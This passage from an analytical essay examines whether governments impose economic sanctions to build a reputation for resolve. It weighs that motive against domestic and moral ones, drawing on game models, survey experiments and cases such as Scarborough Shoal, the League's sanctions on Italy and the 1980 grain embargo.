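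Finally, because sanctions are reversible, imposing them shows that a sender is willing to start harming itself, but not that it will continue. Chamberlain draws a similar distinction between willingness to begin military action and willingness to sustain the losses it brings. She finds that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every threat it made in a crisis to change another state's behaviour, yet after the Cold War most such threats failed. In her account, Iraq's Saddam Hussein expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted because he doubted that the United States would accept the losses needed to remove him. A target could likewise be certain that sanctions were coming and expect to outlast them. Keeping sanctions that hurt the sender in place for years should therefore impress observers more than announcing them, and sanctions on a weak state that barely hurt the sender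 should impress them least.

Reputation can still matter outside war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite evidence of it in government debt, alliances and the treatment of separatists. Statistical studies of sanctions threats test the idea more directly.

### Whether compliance brings relief

A reputation for punishing violators deters other states only if they also expect to escape punishment by complying. In the payoffs used earlier, an unpunished violation gains a state 0.5 and sanctions cost it 1. Let *v* be the chance that the sender imposes sanctions if the state violates, and *w* the chance that it imposes them even if the state complies. Violating is then worth 0.5 − *v* and complying is worth −*w*, so the state complies only if

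*v* − *w* > 0.5.

A sender that punishes 95% of violators and 50% of compliant states fails this test because the difference is 0.45. A sender that punishes 70% of violators and 10% of compliant states passes because the difference is 0.60.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that powerful states often have this problem. Power makes their threats more believable, but it also makes it easier for them to make new demands later. In a survey experiment, 1,028 Americans read about a future crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Those who read that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist than those who read that it had pressed Vietnam for more, and they found its threat just as credible. Participants did draw a lesson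 from China's treatment of a third country, although the lesson was about restraint.

According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Iraq stopped making concessions on its weapons in the 1990s when Saddam concluded that compliance would not end the sanctions. The paper contrasts these cases with Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Iran did so even though the United States had helped to overthrow the Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme in 2003. A sender with a poor record can therefore still make a believable offer if it ties each punishment to a specific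 demand.

### Punishing a rival and sparing an ally

Suppose a sender sanctions a rival for testing a missile, then does nothing when an ally tests the same missile. The sender's other rivals may change their minds about why it punished the first one, even though it has already shown that it will punish rivals.

Suppose they think the sender could be one of three kinds. The percentages are invented for illustration.

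| Kind of sender | Belief after it punishes the rival | Belief after it spares the ally |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes any state that tests | 60% | 0% |
| Punishes rivals that test, but not allies | 15% | 37.5% |
| Punishes rivals whether or not they test | 25% | 62.5% |

Before the ally's test, another rival is certain to face sanctions if it tests a missile and has a 25% chance of facing them if it does not. The difference is 75 percentage points, so the rival does not test. After the sender has spared the ally, the chance of sanctions without a test rises to 62.5%. The difference falls to 37.5 points, and the rival tests even though it knows the sender will punish it. Other allies, which had expected a 60% chance of sanctions, now expect none and test as well.

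The effect on rivals depends on how hostile they already thought the sender was. If they had put the chance of the third kind at 5% and the second at 35%, the difference would still be 0.875 after the ally's test, and they would keep holding back. They might also accept an excuse, for example that the ally had privately agreed to stop testing. The sender would then keep some of its reputation for treating states equally.

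Punishing the ally would have been far more informative, because only the first kind of sender would do it, while all three kinds would have punished the rival.

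## Evidence that senders punish for the sake of reputation

How often governments carry out their threats of sanctions may help show whether they impose sanctions partly to protect their reputations.

### How often senders follow through

Kleinberg examined 275 threats of sanctions that 30 governments made against 72 targets between 1971 and 2000. The target gave in or settled in 92 cases and resisted in the other 183. Senders that met resistance imposed sanctions only slightly more often than they withdrew, in 98 cases compared with 85, counting the few stalled disputes as withdrawals. Democracies made 71 of the 85 withdrawals, and the United States made more than half of all the threats.

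The 98 impositions and 85 withdrawals do not settle whether senders care about their reputations. Some of the governments that imposed sanctions may have hoped that the target would yield once the losses began, and others may have wanted to satisfy voters. A government that withdrew may have valued its reputation but decided that protecting it was not worth the harm those particular sanctions would do to its own country, as Clinton may have done over China.

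The withdrawals count against the simplest version of the chain-store argument. In Kreps and Wilson's example, even a weak sender punishes every violation while five or more occasions remain, and the United States could expect far more disputes than that.

The count also misses some of the most relevant cases. A government that fears being caught bluffing will avoid making threats it would not carry out, and the data include only threats that were made. Kleinberg also leaves out sanctions that governments imposed without a recorded threat. Some of these punished the target for something it had already done, as a sender that wants to make an example of someone might well do.

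### What would reveal the motive

Records of private deliberation are better evidence than public statements, because a leader who wants to look resolute has reason to talk about resolve in public. Private records are especially useful if officials name the governments they hope to impress.

Punishment that the sender does not expect to change the target's behaviour is another sign, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the sender may have other reasons to punish. Baldwin argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that a government can reasonably choose sanctions with little chance of success if war and the other options look worse. It may also want to hurt the target whether or not the target complies. Baldwin uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man buys a bullet and his enemy buys a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the bullet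 was a good investment because it made the enemy spend the money, even though it will never kill him.

The chain-store argument's most distinctive prediction is that senders will punish more often when many similar challengers might follow. Political scientist Ketian Zhang (2019) cites an experiment by Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter in which most participants invested more in their reputations when they believed a game would be repeated many times. She also cites Walter's finding that governments may fight one separatist group to discourage others. These results make the motive plausible, but neither concerns sanctions.

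### China in the South China Sea

Zhang tests the prediction on China's disputes with its neighbours over islands, reefs and oil in the South China Sea. Her "cost-balancing theory" covers every kind of coercion, from cancelled meetings and trade bans to military force. It includes "gray-zone" coercion, in which civilian agencies use physical force, such as ramming another country's ships.

In this theory, the main benefit of coercion is that other states come to see China as willing to defend its interests. The economic cost is the risk of losing markets or supplies that China needs. There is also a geopolitical cost, because the target may respond by moving closer to its allies, above all the United States. The theory makes four predictions:

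- If China has little need to show resolve, it does not coerce.
- If the need is high and the economic cost is low, it coerces.
- If both are high, it coerces only over issues of the highest importance, such as Taiwan.
- If coercion risks a geopolitical backlash, China prefers non-military means.

Zhang (2023) keeps these rules in *The Cost-Balancing Theory*, a chapter of her book *China's Gambit*. She presents them as a consequence of global supply chains and finance, which force governments to weigh security against economic losses.

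Zhang measures China's need to show resolve by the number of challenges it faced and how much publicity they received, so as not to infer that need merely from the fact that China acted. She reasons that a government expects more imitators when several states defy it at once or when the whole region has read about the defiance. She read 11,621 news agency reports and removed those about China's own coercion, because including them would have mixed the cause with the result.

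She checked these measures against foreign ministry yearbooks, defence white papers and internal reports by government institutes. She also interviewed former officials, government analysts and scholars. Her results for 1990 to 2015 fall into three periods.

| Period | Need to show resolve | Economic cost | Risk of backlash | China's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | High | Low | Low | Coercion, some of it military |
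| 2000–06 | Low | High | High | No coercion |
| 2007–15 | High | Low | High | Coercion, none of it military |

Some of the internal documents name observers. In 1992 a publication of the State Oceanic Administration, which then managed China's maritime affairs, argued that China had to show more resolve to stop great powers from investing in Vietnamese oil exploration in waters China claimed. Analysts Zhang interviewed used the Chinese proverb "kill the chicken to scare the monkey."

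The quiet years from 2000 to 2006 matter as much to her argument as the active ones, because any punishment could be attributed to a concern for reputation if the theory did not also have to explain restraint. During these years the other claimants challenged China less often, and official reports described the region as stable. China also wanted a free-trade area with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It had few other possible partners, while ASEAN could turn to Japan, the United States or Europe.

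By April 2009 the negotiations were complete, and the financial crisis had made the region more dependent on Chinese demand. The economic cost of coercion had fallen as challenges were increasing again. Zhang (2023), in *Coercion in the South China Sea*, gives the same two reasons for the earlier restraint.

The two reasons are hard to separate in this test, however, because in all three periods the need to show resolve was high when the economic cost was low, and low when the cost was high. A government that cared only about trade could have produced the same pattern. More challenges also give a government more occasions to retaliate, even if it doesn't care about its reputation. Zhang finds that China responded to fewer than 40% of challenges even at its most active. She explains that no state has the resources to answer every challenge, but this still differs from the behavior of the chain-store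 company, which fights every rival.

One case makes it somewhat easier to tell the motives apart. On 10 April 2012 a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal, which both countries claim. In earlier incidents China had used diplomacy to get fishermen released. This time it sent patrol ships, kept 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas out of its ports and ended high-level visits. The banana ban lasted about a month, and Philippine media put the losses from it at roughly $23 million.

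Zhang attributes the harsher response to what the Philippines had done in the meantime. It had challenged China repeatedly in 2011, and it released photographs of the arrested fishermen, which Reuters reported on before China acted. Analysts told her that the Philippines and Vietnam would have taken inaction as permission to challenge China. A former government analyst said Beijing was also thinking about Japan, with which it had a growing dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and a Japanese diplomat agreed.

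Most of these interviews took place three or four years later, when the interviewees may have settled on a flattering explanation. But the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, expressed the idea at the time, writing on 8 May 2012 that China would not mind creating a "Scarborough model" to deter any transgression.

China may also have acted partly to win control of the shoal, where its ships stayed after the Philippine ones eventually withdrew. And it blamed the banana ban on pests, which is odd if the ban was meant as a warning. Zhang suggests that China rarely announces its sanctions because silence helps it avoid World Trade Organization rules. Vietnamese officials could probably guess the real reason for the ban, but an open announcement would have left less doubt.

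### Reputation on the cheap

The sanctions over Scarborough Shoal cost China very little. According to a Chinese commerce official whom Zhang quotes, trade between the two countries made up 30% of the Philippines' total trade and less than 1% of China's. Her theory implies that this is typical, because concern for reputation leads China to impose sanctions when they cost it little, and China usually holds back when they cost it a lot.

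This limits how far Zhang's evidence supports the argument from reputation, which matters mainly for sanctions that hurt the sender. Under her theory, China accepts high costs only over an issue like Taiwan, which may be reason enough to act even without a concern for reputation.

A sender that wants to avoid looking weak has to do something, but it gains nothing by suffering more than necessary, so a punishment that does it little harm still makes sense. The officials and analysts in Zhang's study mostly express worry about what others would conclude if China did nothing. They seldom talk about proving that China can bear pain.

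This is less certain for other governments. The League of Nations in 1935 and the United States in 1980 imposed sanctions that reduced the senders' own trade, and in both cases people at the time had other potential aggressors in mind.

### The League of Nations and Italy

The League of Nations was meant to work partly by general deterrence. According to Harrison, in *Key issues in economic warfare*, its architects hoped that the threat of blockade would deter aggression by any power that wanted to overturn the international order. The threat succeeded twice against small states, according to the history website Bunk, turning back a Yugoslav incursion into Albania in 1921 and helping to end a border war between Greece and Bulgaria in 1925.

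The League therefore had a record to protect when Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. It applied sanctions to Italy from 11 October 1935 to 15 July 1936, according to EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy*.

Smith, in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, concludes from British cabinet and Foreign Office papers that Britain took the lead "consciously, if reluctantly", and that the League would probably not have acted without it. We would expect such reluctance from a weak type that feels obliged to punish, but also from a government under pressure at home.

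The League's members also thought the sanctions might work. According to a CIA review of the historian Nicholas Mulder's work on sanctions, the members expected Italy to feel serious economic pain before its army reached the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa. If so, they had an ordinary reason to impose sanctions, which was to stop the war. The League's founders had wanted to deter aggressors in general, but we can't infer from this how much that aim influenced the governments that voted in 1935.

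Those governments tried to limit their own losses. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported that Poland endorsed all the sanctions, including a ban on buying Italian goods, but reserved the right to accept warships that Italy was building for it. The League stopped Italy from importing scrap iron and iron ore, which its metal industry hardly used, but still let it import pig iron and steel billets. Winston Churchill, quoted in TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia*, called the result "such half-hearted sanctions as the aggressor would tolerate".

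An oil embargo would have hurt Italy far more, and the CIA review notes that Mussolini later said he was relieved to have escaped one. But the United States, the largest oil producer, did not belong to the League. According to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*, the Senate refused to give President Franklin Roosevelt the power to impose an oil embargo.

The end of the League's sanctions against Italy is better evidence of the motive than their beginning. Italian troops entered Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936. After that, sanctions had little chance of saving Ethiopia, and the main reason left to continue them was to show other aggressors that conquest would hurt their economies. The League lifted them about ten weeks later. Its members may have thought that failed sanctions would deter nobody, but they were clearly unwilling to keep harming their own economies for deterrence alone.

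### The grain embargo of 1980

On 4 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would restrict grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan the previous month. In *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), the Heritage Foundation reported that Carter cancelled contracts for 17 million tons of corn, wheat and soybeans. He let another 8 million tons go ahead because he felt bound by a 1975 agreement with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation thought the embargo's aims had been ambiguous from the start and that this exception weakened it.

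The records of the National Security Council do not make the aims much clearer. Two days before the announcement, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski (1980), listed 26 decisions from that day's meeting in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. They included recalling the ambassador, reducing Soviet fishing rights and tightening export controls, but not an embargo on grain. The United States would restrict exports more than its allies did only if this would not put American companies at a disadvantage. The grain embargo that followed was a much larger sacrifice.

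The memorandum does not cite other potential aggressors as a reason for these measures. It mentions other countries for different reasons. Washington wanted its allies to deny the Soviet Union credit, and it wanted more broadcasts to Muslim countries about what Soviet troops were doing in Afghanistan. In his address, Carter warned that aggression becomes contagious if nobody opposes it. But he also worried about where the Soviet Union would go next, which is a reason to punish it even if no other state is watching.

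Baldwin explains that losing a large export order could be useful to the United States even if the Soviet army stayed where it was, because the loss made Carter's concern more believable than a diplomatic protest would have. Any government can say that it is alarmed without giving anything up, so words alone reveal little. Baldwin objects to calling such sanctions "merely symbolic", because changing what other governments think is a normal aim of foreign policy and sanctions are one way to pursue it.

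He also points out that Carter had no really neutral option. The United States had already agreed to sell the Soviet Union 25 million tons of grain in 1980, so doing nothing would have meant completing the largest Russian grain deal on record just after the invasion. The embargo's effect on reputation should therefore be measured against what other governments would have thought if the grain had kept flowing, not what they thought before the invasion.

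On this view, the sender's losses make the signal credible but also make the policy less successful, because a government would always prefer to send the same message with smaller losses. Baldwin notes that an attack on Soviet forces would have been even more convincing than the embargo, but that Washington thought the losses would be too great. Carter's decision to deliver the 8 million tons reduced both the loss to American farmers and the force of the message.

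A sanction that hurts the sender can signal something other than resolve, however. Baldwin cites the argument that most countries would have thought Britain approved of the white-minority government in Rhodesia if Britain had not imposed sanctions in the 1960s. Countries that saw the sanctions would have learned which governments Britain condemned, but much less about whether it would carry out a threat in another dispute. The grain embargo could have signaled either resolve or condemnation, since a government that only wanted to show how strongly it condemned the invasion would have had the same reason to accept the loss.

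## Domestic audiences and moral expression as rival explanations

President Carter may have stopped grain sales to the Soviet Union for reasons unrelated to what other aggressors would conclude. At least four other motives could explain why governments impose sanctions that hurt their own economies:

- A leader may expect voters to approve.
- An industry or other organized group may press for sanctions because it gains from them, for example by losing a foreign competitor.
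- A government in difficulty at home may want to divert attention.
- Officials may want to condemn or punish conduct they think wrong, whatever happens afterwards.

All four could operate even if no potential violator were watching.

### Condemnation and retribution

In a 1967 article on the sanctions against Rhodesia, sociologist Johan Galtung argued that a government sometimes cannot use force but would seem complicit if it did nothing (quoted in Whang, *Playing to the Home Crowd?*). Sanctions then let it tell everyone that it disapproves. Galtung called this function "expressive", as opposed to the "instrumental" one of making the target comply.

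In 1986 the political scientist James Lindsay listed five aims of sanctions: compliance, subversion of the target's government, deterrence, international symbolism and domestic symbolism. Seeking a reputation for resolve can fall under two of them. A sender that wants to look resolute abroad is pursuing international symbolism, and if it hopes to prevent later violations, it is also pursuing deterrence.

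Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, adds retribution, which means harming a wrongdoer in return for the wrong. Unlike punishment meant to deter or compel, retribution succeeds as soon as the target suffers, whether or not anyone's conduct changes. This would explain why governments keep using sanctions that rarely change policy.

Nossal thinks retribution was part of Carter's motive in 1980. Carter said the Soviet Union had to pay "a concrete price" for its aggression. Warren Christopher, then deputy secretary of state, said the administration would keep the sanctions long enough to make Moscow pay some cost and had no plans to set a date for lifting them. Nossal finds little sign that Washington wanted to impress other states. He also notes that Carter had responded inconsistently to three other invasions in 1979: Vietnam's of Cambodia, China's of Vietnam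 and Tanzania's of Uganda.

These statements are weaker evidence for retribution than Nossal suggests, because a government that wanted to deter others would also talk about punishing the aggressor. Donald McHenry, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that no state would be safe from a more powerful neighbour if the world seemed to condone the invasion. Nossal takes this as a warning to the Soviet Union, but McHenry's point applies equally to any strong state with weak neighbours.

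### Approval at home

Whang tested whether American presidents gain popularity from sanctions, using monthly Gallup approval ratings from 1948 to 1999 and the dates of 168 sanctions. Popularity might also influence the decision to impose sanctions, so Whang estimated the two effects together. New sanctions raise approval by 1.2 percentage points the next month if presidents react to past polls, and by 3.3 points if they anticipate how the public will respond.

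The higher figure is hard to believe, since the same model gives a gain of only 3.2 points when a president starts a more serious international crisis. Later research casts doubt on any gain. *Using economic sanctions does not boost a president's approval rating, study finds* (Diepenbrock 2017) describes a University of Kansas study of all presidential sanctions from 1978 to 2005. *Experience Open to Interpretation* also finds that presidents do not gain popularity after imposing sanctions or lose it after making an empty threat.

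*Experience Open to Interpretation* finds that presidents are more likely to carry out a threat after a period of low approval. They may be seeking a gain in popularity that they don't get.

Whang also assumes that sanctions cost the sender almost nothing, because trade with the target is usually worth much less than 1% of the sender's economy. The wish for approval therefore best explains sanctions that cost the sender little. It is a less convincing explanation for measures like the grain embargo, which hurt a large and organized group of voters.

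### Interest groups and diversion

Public-choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics, treats sanctions as the outcome of a contest between groups for and against them. In this theory, sanctions are much like other trade regulations. *Sanctioning South Africa* (1989) explains that they reduce a country's total income but redistribute what is left, so some people in the sender's economy gain.

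In *Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions*, Kaempfer and Lowenberg (2000) point out that the American sanctions of 1986 against South Africa restricted imports of steel, textiles and farm products, all of which competed with American goods. European governments exempted South African coal from their own sanctions because they depended on it. Kaempfer and Lowenberg conclude that the American and European governments chose the products for purely domestic reasons. But even if lobbying determined which products the sanctions covered, it may not explain why legislators wanted to punish South Africa.

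Kaempfer and Lowenberg accept that some sanctions mainly please people who want their government to take a moral stand. Canada, for example, banned South African Airways from landing, although the airline had never flown there. Such gestures usually do the sender little harm. Kaempfer and Lowenberg count Carter's grain embargo against the Soviet Union as an exception, because it caused huge losses for American farmers and exporters and perhaps hurt Carter politically, while the Soviet Union could buy grain elsewhere.

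Voters limit what interest groups can achieve. Research by Elena McLean and Taehee Whang, cited in *Enhancing public support for international sanctions* (Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko, 2026), found that the public supports sanctions more when the issue is prominent. Industries presumably have more influence over disputes that few voters follow.

There is also some evidence that leaders use sanctions to divert attention from problems at home. *Divert when it does not hurt* (Attia 2024) finds that between 1989 and 2015 American presidents imposed sanctions more often when unemployment was high and their party was weak in Congress. *Three Essays on the Initiation and Consequences of Economic Sanctions* (Liou 2024) finds that governments use sanctions more when they face both mass nonviolent protest and a strong opposition in the legislature, but finds no similar effect for violent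 unrest. The evidence from Whang's earlier data is less consistent, since changes in unemployment did not predict sanctions and inflation did so in only one of the two models.

### Why voters support costly sanctions

Survey experiments can show which consequences of sanctions voters care about. Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017), in *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, asked 1,738 people in the United States to rate proposed sanctions against a country that had invaded a neighbour or attacked a minority. They varied the likely results described to participants.

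| Change in the expected result | Effect on support (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Sanctions will probably or certainly deter the target from doing it again, rather than being unlikely to | +1.2 |
| They will make meaningful progress towards stopping the abuse, rather than imperceptible progress | +0.6 |
| They will harm the target's economy severely, rather than imperceptibly | At most +0.5 |
| They could deter other countries | +0.33 |
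| They will cost 10,000 American jobs, rather than 100 | −0.9 |

Participants valued general deterrence, but not very much. In the researchers' model, each tenfold increase in job losses reduces support by about 0.45 points, so the prospect of deterring other countries would offset an increase from 1,000 lost jobs to about 5,400. This estimate may understate the importance of general deterrence, because participants read only that sanctions "could" deter others, while some read that they would "certainly" deter the target.

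Liou asked why information about human rights abuses makes people want sanctions. In a September 2022 study, 2,204 Americans read about an unnamed country that their government planned to sanction. Those who also read that a United Nations expert had condemned torture and police violence there supported the sanctions more, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Participants then rated four possible reasons for their answers: a threat to the United States, damage to its "reputation and image" if it did nothing, empathy, and moral obligation.

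Only concern for reputation explained a statistically significant part of the increase. Liou calls it the main driver of support, but it accounted for only about 20% of the increase. When the information came from Human Rights Watch instead, reputation accounted for about 16%. The estimate for moral obligation was slightly higher, at 19%, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

The question also was not about resolve, so a participant might have worried either that the United States would look weak or that it would look indifferent to torture. The unnamed country had not defied an American threat, so inaction would not have meant backing down.

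*The Accommodation Dilemma* (Walter 2023) bears more directly on the argument about resolve. In experiments across Europe, voters tended to become less willing to compromise with an uncooperative state when they read that giving in would damage their own side's reputation. They became more willing when they read about the economic cost of standing firm. When they read about both, the results varied from case to case.

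Moral concerns also affect public support for sanctions. In *Human rights violations and public support for sanctions*, a desire to "do something" made people more eager to punish a country's leaders and less concerned about harm to its population. *Public support for economic sanctions* finds that people are less likely to support sanctions that cause great suffering for the target country's public.

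These results make it harder to separate domestic politics from reputation. Suppose a president cares only about re-election and imposes sanctions because voters want the country to look firm abroad. The president's private records would be full of polls, and a historian could reasonably conclude that the motive was electoral. But the president would not have imposed the sanctions if voters had not cared about the country's reputation.

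### Telling the motives apart

The explanations still make different predictions about when, how and against whom governments use sanctions.

| What to examine | If the motive is domestic politics | If the motive is reputation for resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | More sanctions near elections or when the leader is unpopular | No direct link to the sender's elections |
| Publicity | The leader makes sure voters hear about the sanctions | The leader makes sure potential violators hear about them |
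| Target | Countries that voters dislike or that compete with domestic industries | Countries whose punishment would worry potential violators |
| Duration | Sanctions end when attention fades, unless a group profits from them | Sanctions continue while potential violators are watching |
| Likely later violators | Their number makes no difference | More of them means more punishment |

A government that wanted only retribution would choose its targets by how wrong their conduct seemed, regardless of elections or the number of later violators.

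Researchers have tested timing most thoroughly, with mixed results. Whang found that presidents were no more likely to impose sanctions as an election approached, which counts against a simple electoral motive. The finding that unpopular presidents carry out more threats supports such a motive. However, foreign governments may also doubt the resolve of a president who is weak at home, which would give that president more reason to demonstrate resolve.

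Publicity is a poor test of whether a government imposed sanctions for its reputation or for its voters, unless researchers can tell which audience it had in mind. Heinrich and colleagues cite studies showing that governments impose more sanctions when the media pay attention to human rights abuses. Voters might be demanding action, but more foreign governments also hear about a widely reported abuse and might imitate it. For this reason, Zhang counted publicity as part of China's need to show resolve. Sanctions that a government explained to foreign officials but concealed from its own voters would be much better evidence of a concern for reputation.

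The choice of target offers a more direct test of the electoral motive, because a government concerned only with its reputation would have no reason to care where emigrants from the target country lived. *Sanctioning the Homeland* argues that emigrants from dictatorships often want the American government to punish their former rulers, but that presidents listen only if many of these emigrants live in swing states. It tests this on American sanctions from 1946 to 2005.

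The American embargo on Cuba shows why a long-lasting sanction is hard to interpret. According to Heinrich and colleagues, polls dating back to 1977 suggest that Americans increasingly wanted to end the embargo, although changes in the questions make the trend uncertain. The embargo continued, so general popularity does not explain it well. Kaempfer and Lowenberg note that American sugar producers wanted to keep Cuban sugar out, while Baldwin, whom Nossal quotes, thought the sanctions made Cuba's example less attractive to others. Both explanations predict that the embargo would last.

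The most useful test is whether the use of sanctions varies with the number of likely later violators, because the domestic explanations give that number no role. Zhang's study of China examines it, but the need to show resolve was highest when coercion cost China least, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whang's statistical model of American sanctions includes elections, approval and the economy, but not the number of states that might commit the next violation.

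Walentek (2019) compares the two explanations in a different setting, asking why governments join other countries in imposing sanctions. They may join because they will need one another's help again, or because joining pleases voters. Davis and Ma (2025), in *Sanction Spillover and Trade Diversification*, cite later work by Walentek for the view that sanctions build a reputation that encourages future cooperation. However, this reputation is among fellow senders, and a government could have it without deterring any potential violator.

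### When punishing benefits the leader

Domestic motives compete with reputation as an explanation of why leaders impose sanctions, but they can also make a reputation possible. In the chain-store payoffs, a weak sender gets −1 from punishing a violation and 0 from letting it pass. Suppose that punishing also gives the leader a benefit *d*, which could be votes, an industry's support or the satisfaction of condemning a wrong. The leader then prefers to punish if

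*d* − 1 > 0, or *d* > 1.

A leader with *d* above 1 is a tough type, who would punish even the last of the 20 states, when no reputation is left to protect. Observers who know this will believe the leader's threats, even though the leader may not want to influence them.

Whang derives the same condition from domestic politics. Even if sanctions are certain to fail, a leader gains from imposing them when the benefit from the domestic audience exceeds what the leader loses from the sanctions and their failure. Whang quotes the political scientist Alastair Smith, who observed that sanctions are often popular at home despite their economic cost, so a country may benefit from symbolic ones.

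This gives one reason why a sender might be tough, which Kreps and Wilson left unexplained. It also gives other leaders a reason to imitate a tough sender, as the weak type does in Kreps and Wilson's example. If observers think that an American president might gain at home by punishing violators, even a president who would lose by punishing them has a reputation to protect.

Sanctions that benefit a leader may still leave the country worse off. Whang notes that the leader receives the approval while the public shares the economic losses. Deterrence would be a side effect of such sanctions, and its value would have to exceed those losses for the country to benefit.

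Observers also learn less about a president's resolve from popular sanctions. If almost any president would have imposed them, they do not show that this one would accept losses without public approval. The grain embargo was more informative because Carter imposed it in an election year despite the harm to farmers.

The main objection is that public opinion can change faster than a reputation is supposed to. Suppose *d* is 1.5 while voters are angry and falls to 0.5 once prices rise and jobs disappear. The leader will impose sanctions and later want to lift them. A target that expects this can wait them out, and an observer can plan to do the same. Foreign governments can track the change through public polls. Dilmé and Kolb's model implies that such information would gradually destroy a weak sender's reputation.

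Governments can slow this change somewhat. In the spring of 2022, Kantorowicz and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko asked Germans and Poles how much a full embargo on Russian energy would reduce their country's economic output. The average guesses were 14.2% and 12.2%, far above expert estimates. Giving people the expert estimates raised support for the embargo by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. But it did not make them more willing to do a short task that would raise money for groups campaigning against Russian oil and gas, which suggests the added support was not very strong.

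Anger also varies between violations. Nossal compares two cases in which armed forces shot down a passenger plane. When a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, many Western leaders called it murder and the public discussion turned to sanctions. When an American warship destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290, most called it a tragic accident, and Iran found no international support for sanctions. If a sender punishes only when its voters are angry, a government that expects those voters to excuse or overlook its violation has little reason to fear sanctions.

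A leader who wants to divert voters' attention may also impose sanctions whether or not the other state has complied. A state that therefore expects compliance to bring little relief may violate even though it fully expects the leader to be tough.

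## Whether carrying out sanctions changes what other states do

Some governments that see a sender impose sanctions later face a threat from the same sender and must decide whether to believe it. Researchers can study these cases fairly directly, since each target either gives in or resists. Other governments never receive a threat, perhaps because the earlier sanctions persuaded them to avoid the conduct that would have provoked one. General deterrence depends mainly on these governments, whose decisions are much harder to observe.

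### How a sender's record affects its next threat

Kleinberg used the 275 threats in her data to test whether targets give in more often to senders that have carried out earlier threats. For each sender, she calculated an enforcement score, the share of its resisted threats that it had carried out by the previous year. Suppose a government has made 30 threats. Targets gave in to 10 at once and resisted 20, and the government imposed sanctions in 14 of those 20 cases, so its score is 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. The score excludes the 10 successful threats because the government never had to choose between carrying them out and backing down.

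The score covers disputes with any target over any issue. It ranges from 0 for a sender that always backed down to 1 for one that always followed through. Kleinberg gives a sender 0.5 when it makes its first recorded threat, as if others thought it equally likely to back down or follow through.

She counts a threat as successful if the target made at least some concessions, or agreed to a settlement, before any sanctions began. She estimates how the chance of success varies with the score, holding constant other factors, including trade between the two states, their military strength and their earlier relations.

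| Case | Predicted chance that the threat succeeds |
|---|---|
| Average sender making an unclear threat | 28.7% |
| Same, but the enforcement score is 0.859 instead of 0.685 | 38.1% |
| Same, but the threat states clearly what the sender wants and what it will do | 44.0% |
| Same, but the sender depends more on trade with the target | 22.4% |
| Same, but the sender has a larger military advantage | 18.1% |

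Kleinberg describes the effect of the higher score as a 33% increase, but this is relative to the starting chance and amounts to about nine more successes per 100 threats. Making a threat clear had a larger effect than improving the record, and it costs much less. Trade dependence also mattered, which suggests that targets consider what the sender stands to lose now, as Press would expect, as well as what it did before. The military result surprised Kleinberg, who suggests that a very strong state that threatens only sanctions may look unwilling to use force.

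These figures allow a rough estimate of what one decision is worth. If another target refuses, the sender in the example can raise its score to 15 ÷ 21 = 0.714 by following through, or let it fall to 14 ÷ 21 = 0.667 by backing down. At Kleinberg's rate, this difference changes the next threat's chance of success by about 2.6 percentage points, so following through once would bring at most about half an extra concession over 20 more threats. A sender that had already met 100 refusals would gain only about a tenth of a concession, because one more case hardly changes a long record. By this estimate, a government that makes many threats would need very valuable future concessions to justify one expensive follow-through.

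This calculation assumes that the record causes the difference. It also gives every past case equal weight and treats following through and backing down as equally informative. In Kreps and Wilson's example, by contrast, one retreat destroys the sender's reputation and one more punishment adds nothing to it.

### Other opponents and other issues

If targets learn from a sender's past conduct, they should learn most from how it has treated them in particular. Kleinberg tested this by recalculating each score from the sender's earlier disputes with the same target. The recalculated score had no detectable effect, either in all 275 cases or in the 188 that involved pairs of states with more than one dispute.

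Kleinberg suggests that most targets had too little direct experience of a sender to judge it, so they relied on its more frequent dealings with others. This is possible, but reputation may not be the explanation. Some governments may threaten sanctions only after preparing them carefully and securing support at home. They would seldom back down, and their threats would often succeed because they were serious, even if targets knew nothing of their history. Kleinberg controls for whether the sender is the United States, but not for lasting differences among the other 29 senders.

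She also examined 133 threats over trade practices and economic reforms. A stronger general record was again associated with more success for the sender. The sender's record in trade disputes alone made no clear difference, but when she included both records in the model, a stronger trade record was associated with less success.

Kleinberg's explanation is that governments that regularly impose trade sanctions may look protectionist. Targets then suspect that such a government wants to keep their goods out and will find a reason to do so whatever they concede. They therefore have little to gain by giving in, as in the earlier cases where compliance brought no relief.

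The result is less clear than it looks because the general score includes the trade disputes. If two senders have the same general score and one has the stronger trade record, that sender must have followed through less often on other issues, which might be why its threats fail. Either way, the findings do not support the claim that every threat carried out makes the next one more effective.

### Recent retreats by the United States

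*Sending a Message*, by the political scientist Timothy Peterson, examines whether responses to American sanctions threats between 1971 and 2000 depended on how Washington had recently treated other states that resisted. Because the study covers only one sender, lasting differences between sending governments cannot explain its results. According to PoliSciData's summary, *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in if the United States had recently backed down, and weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in if it had recently imposed sanctions.

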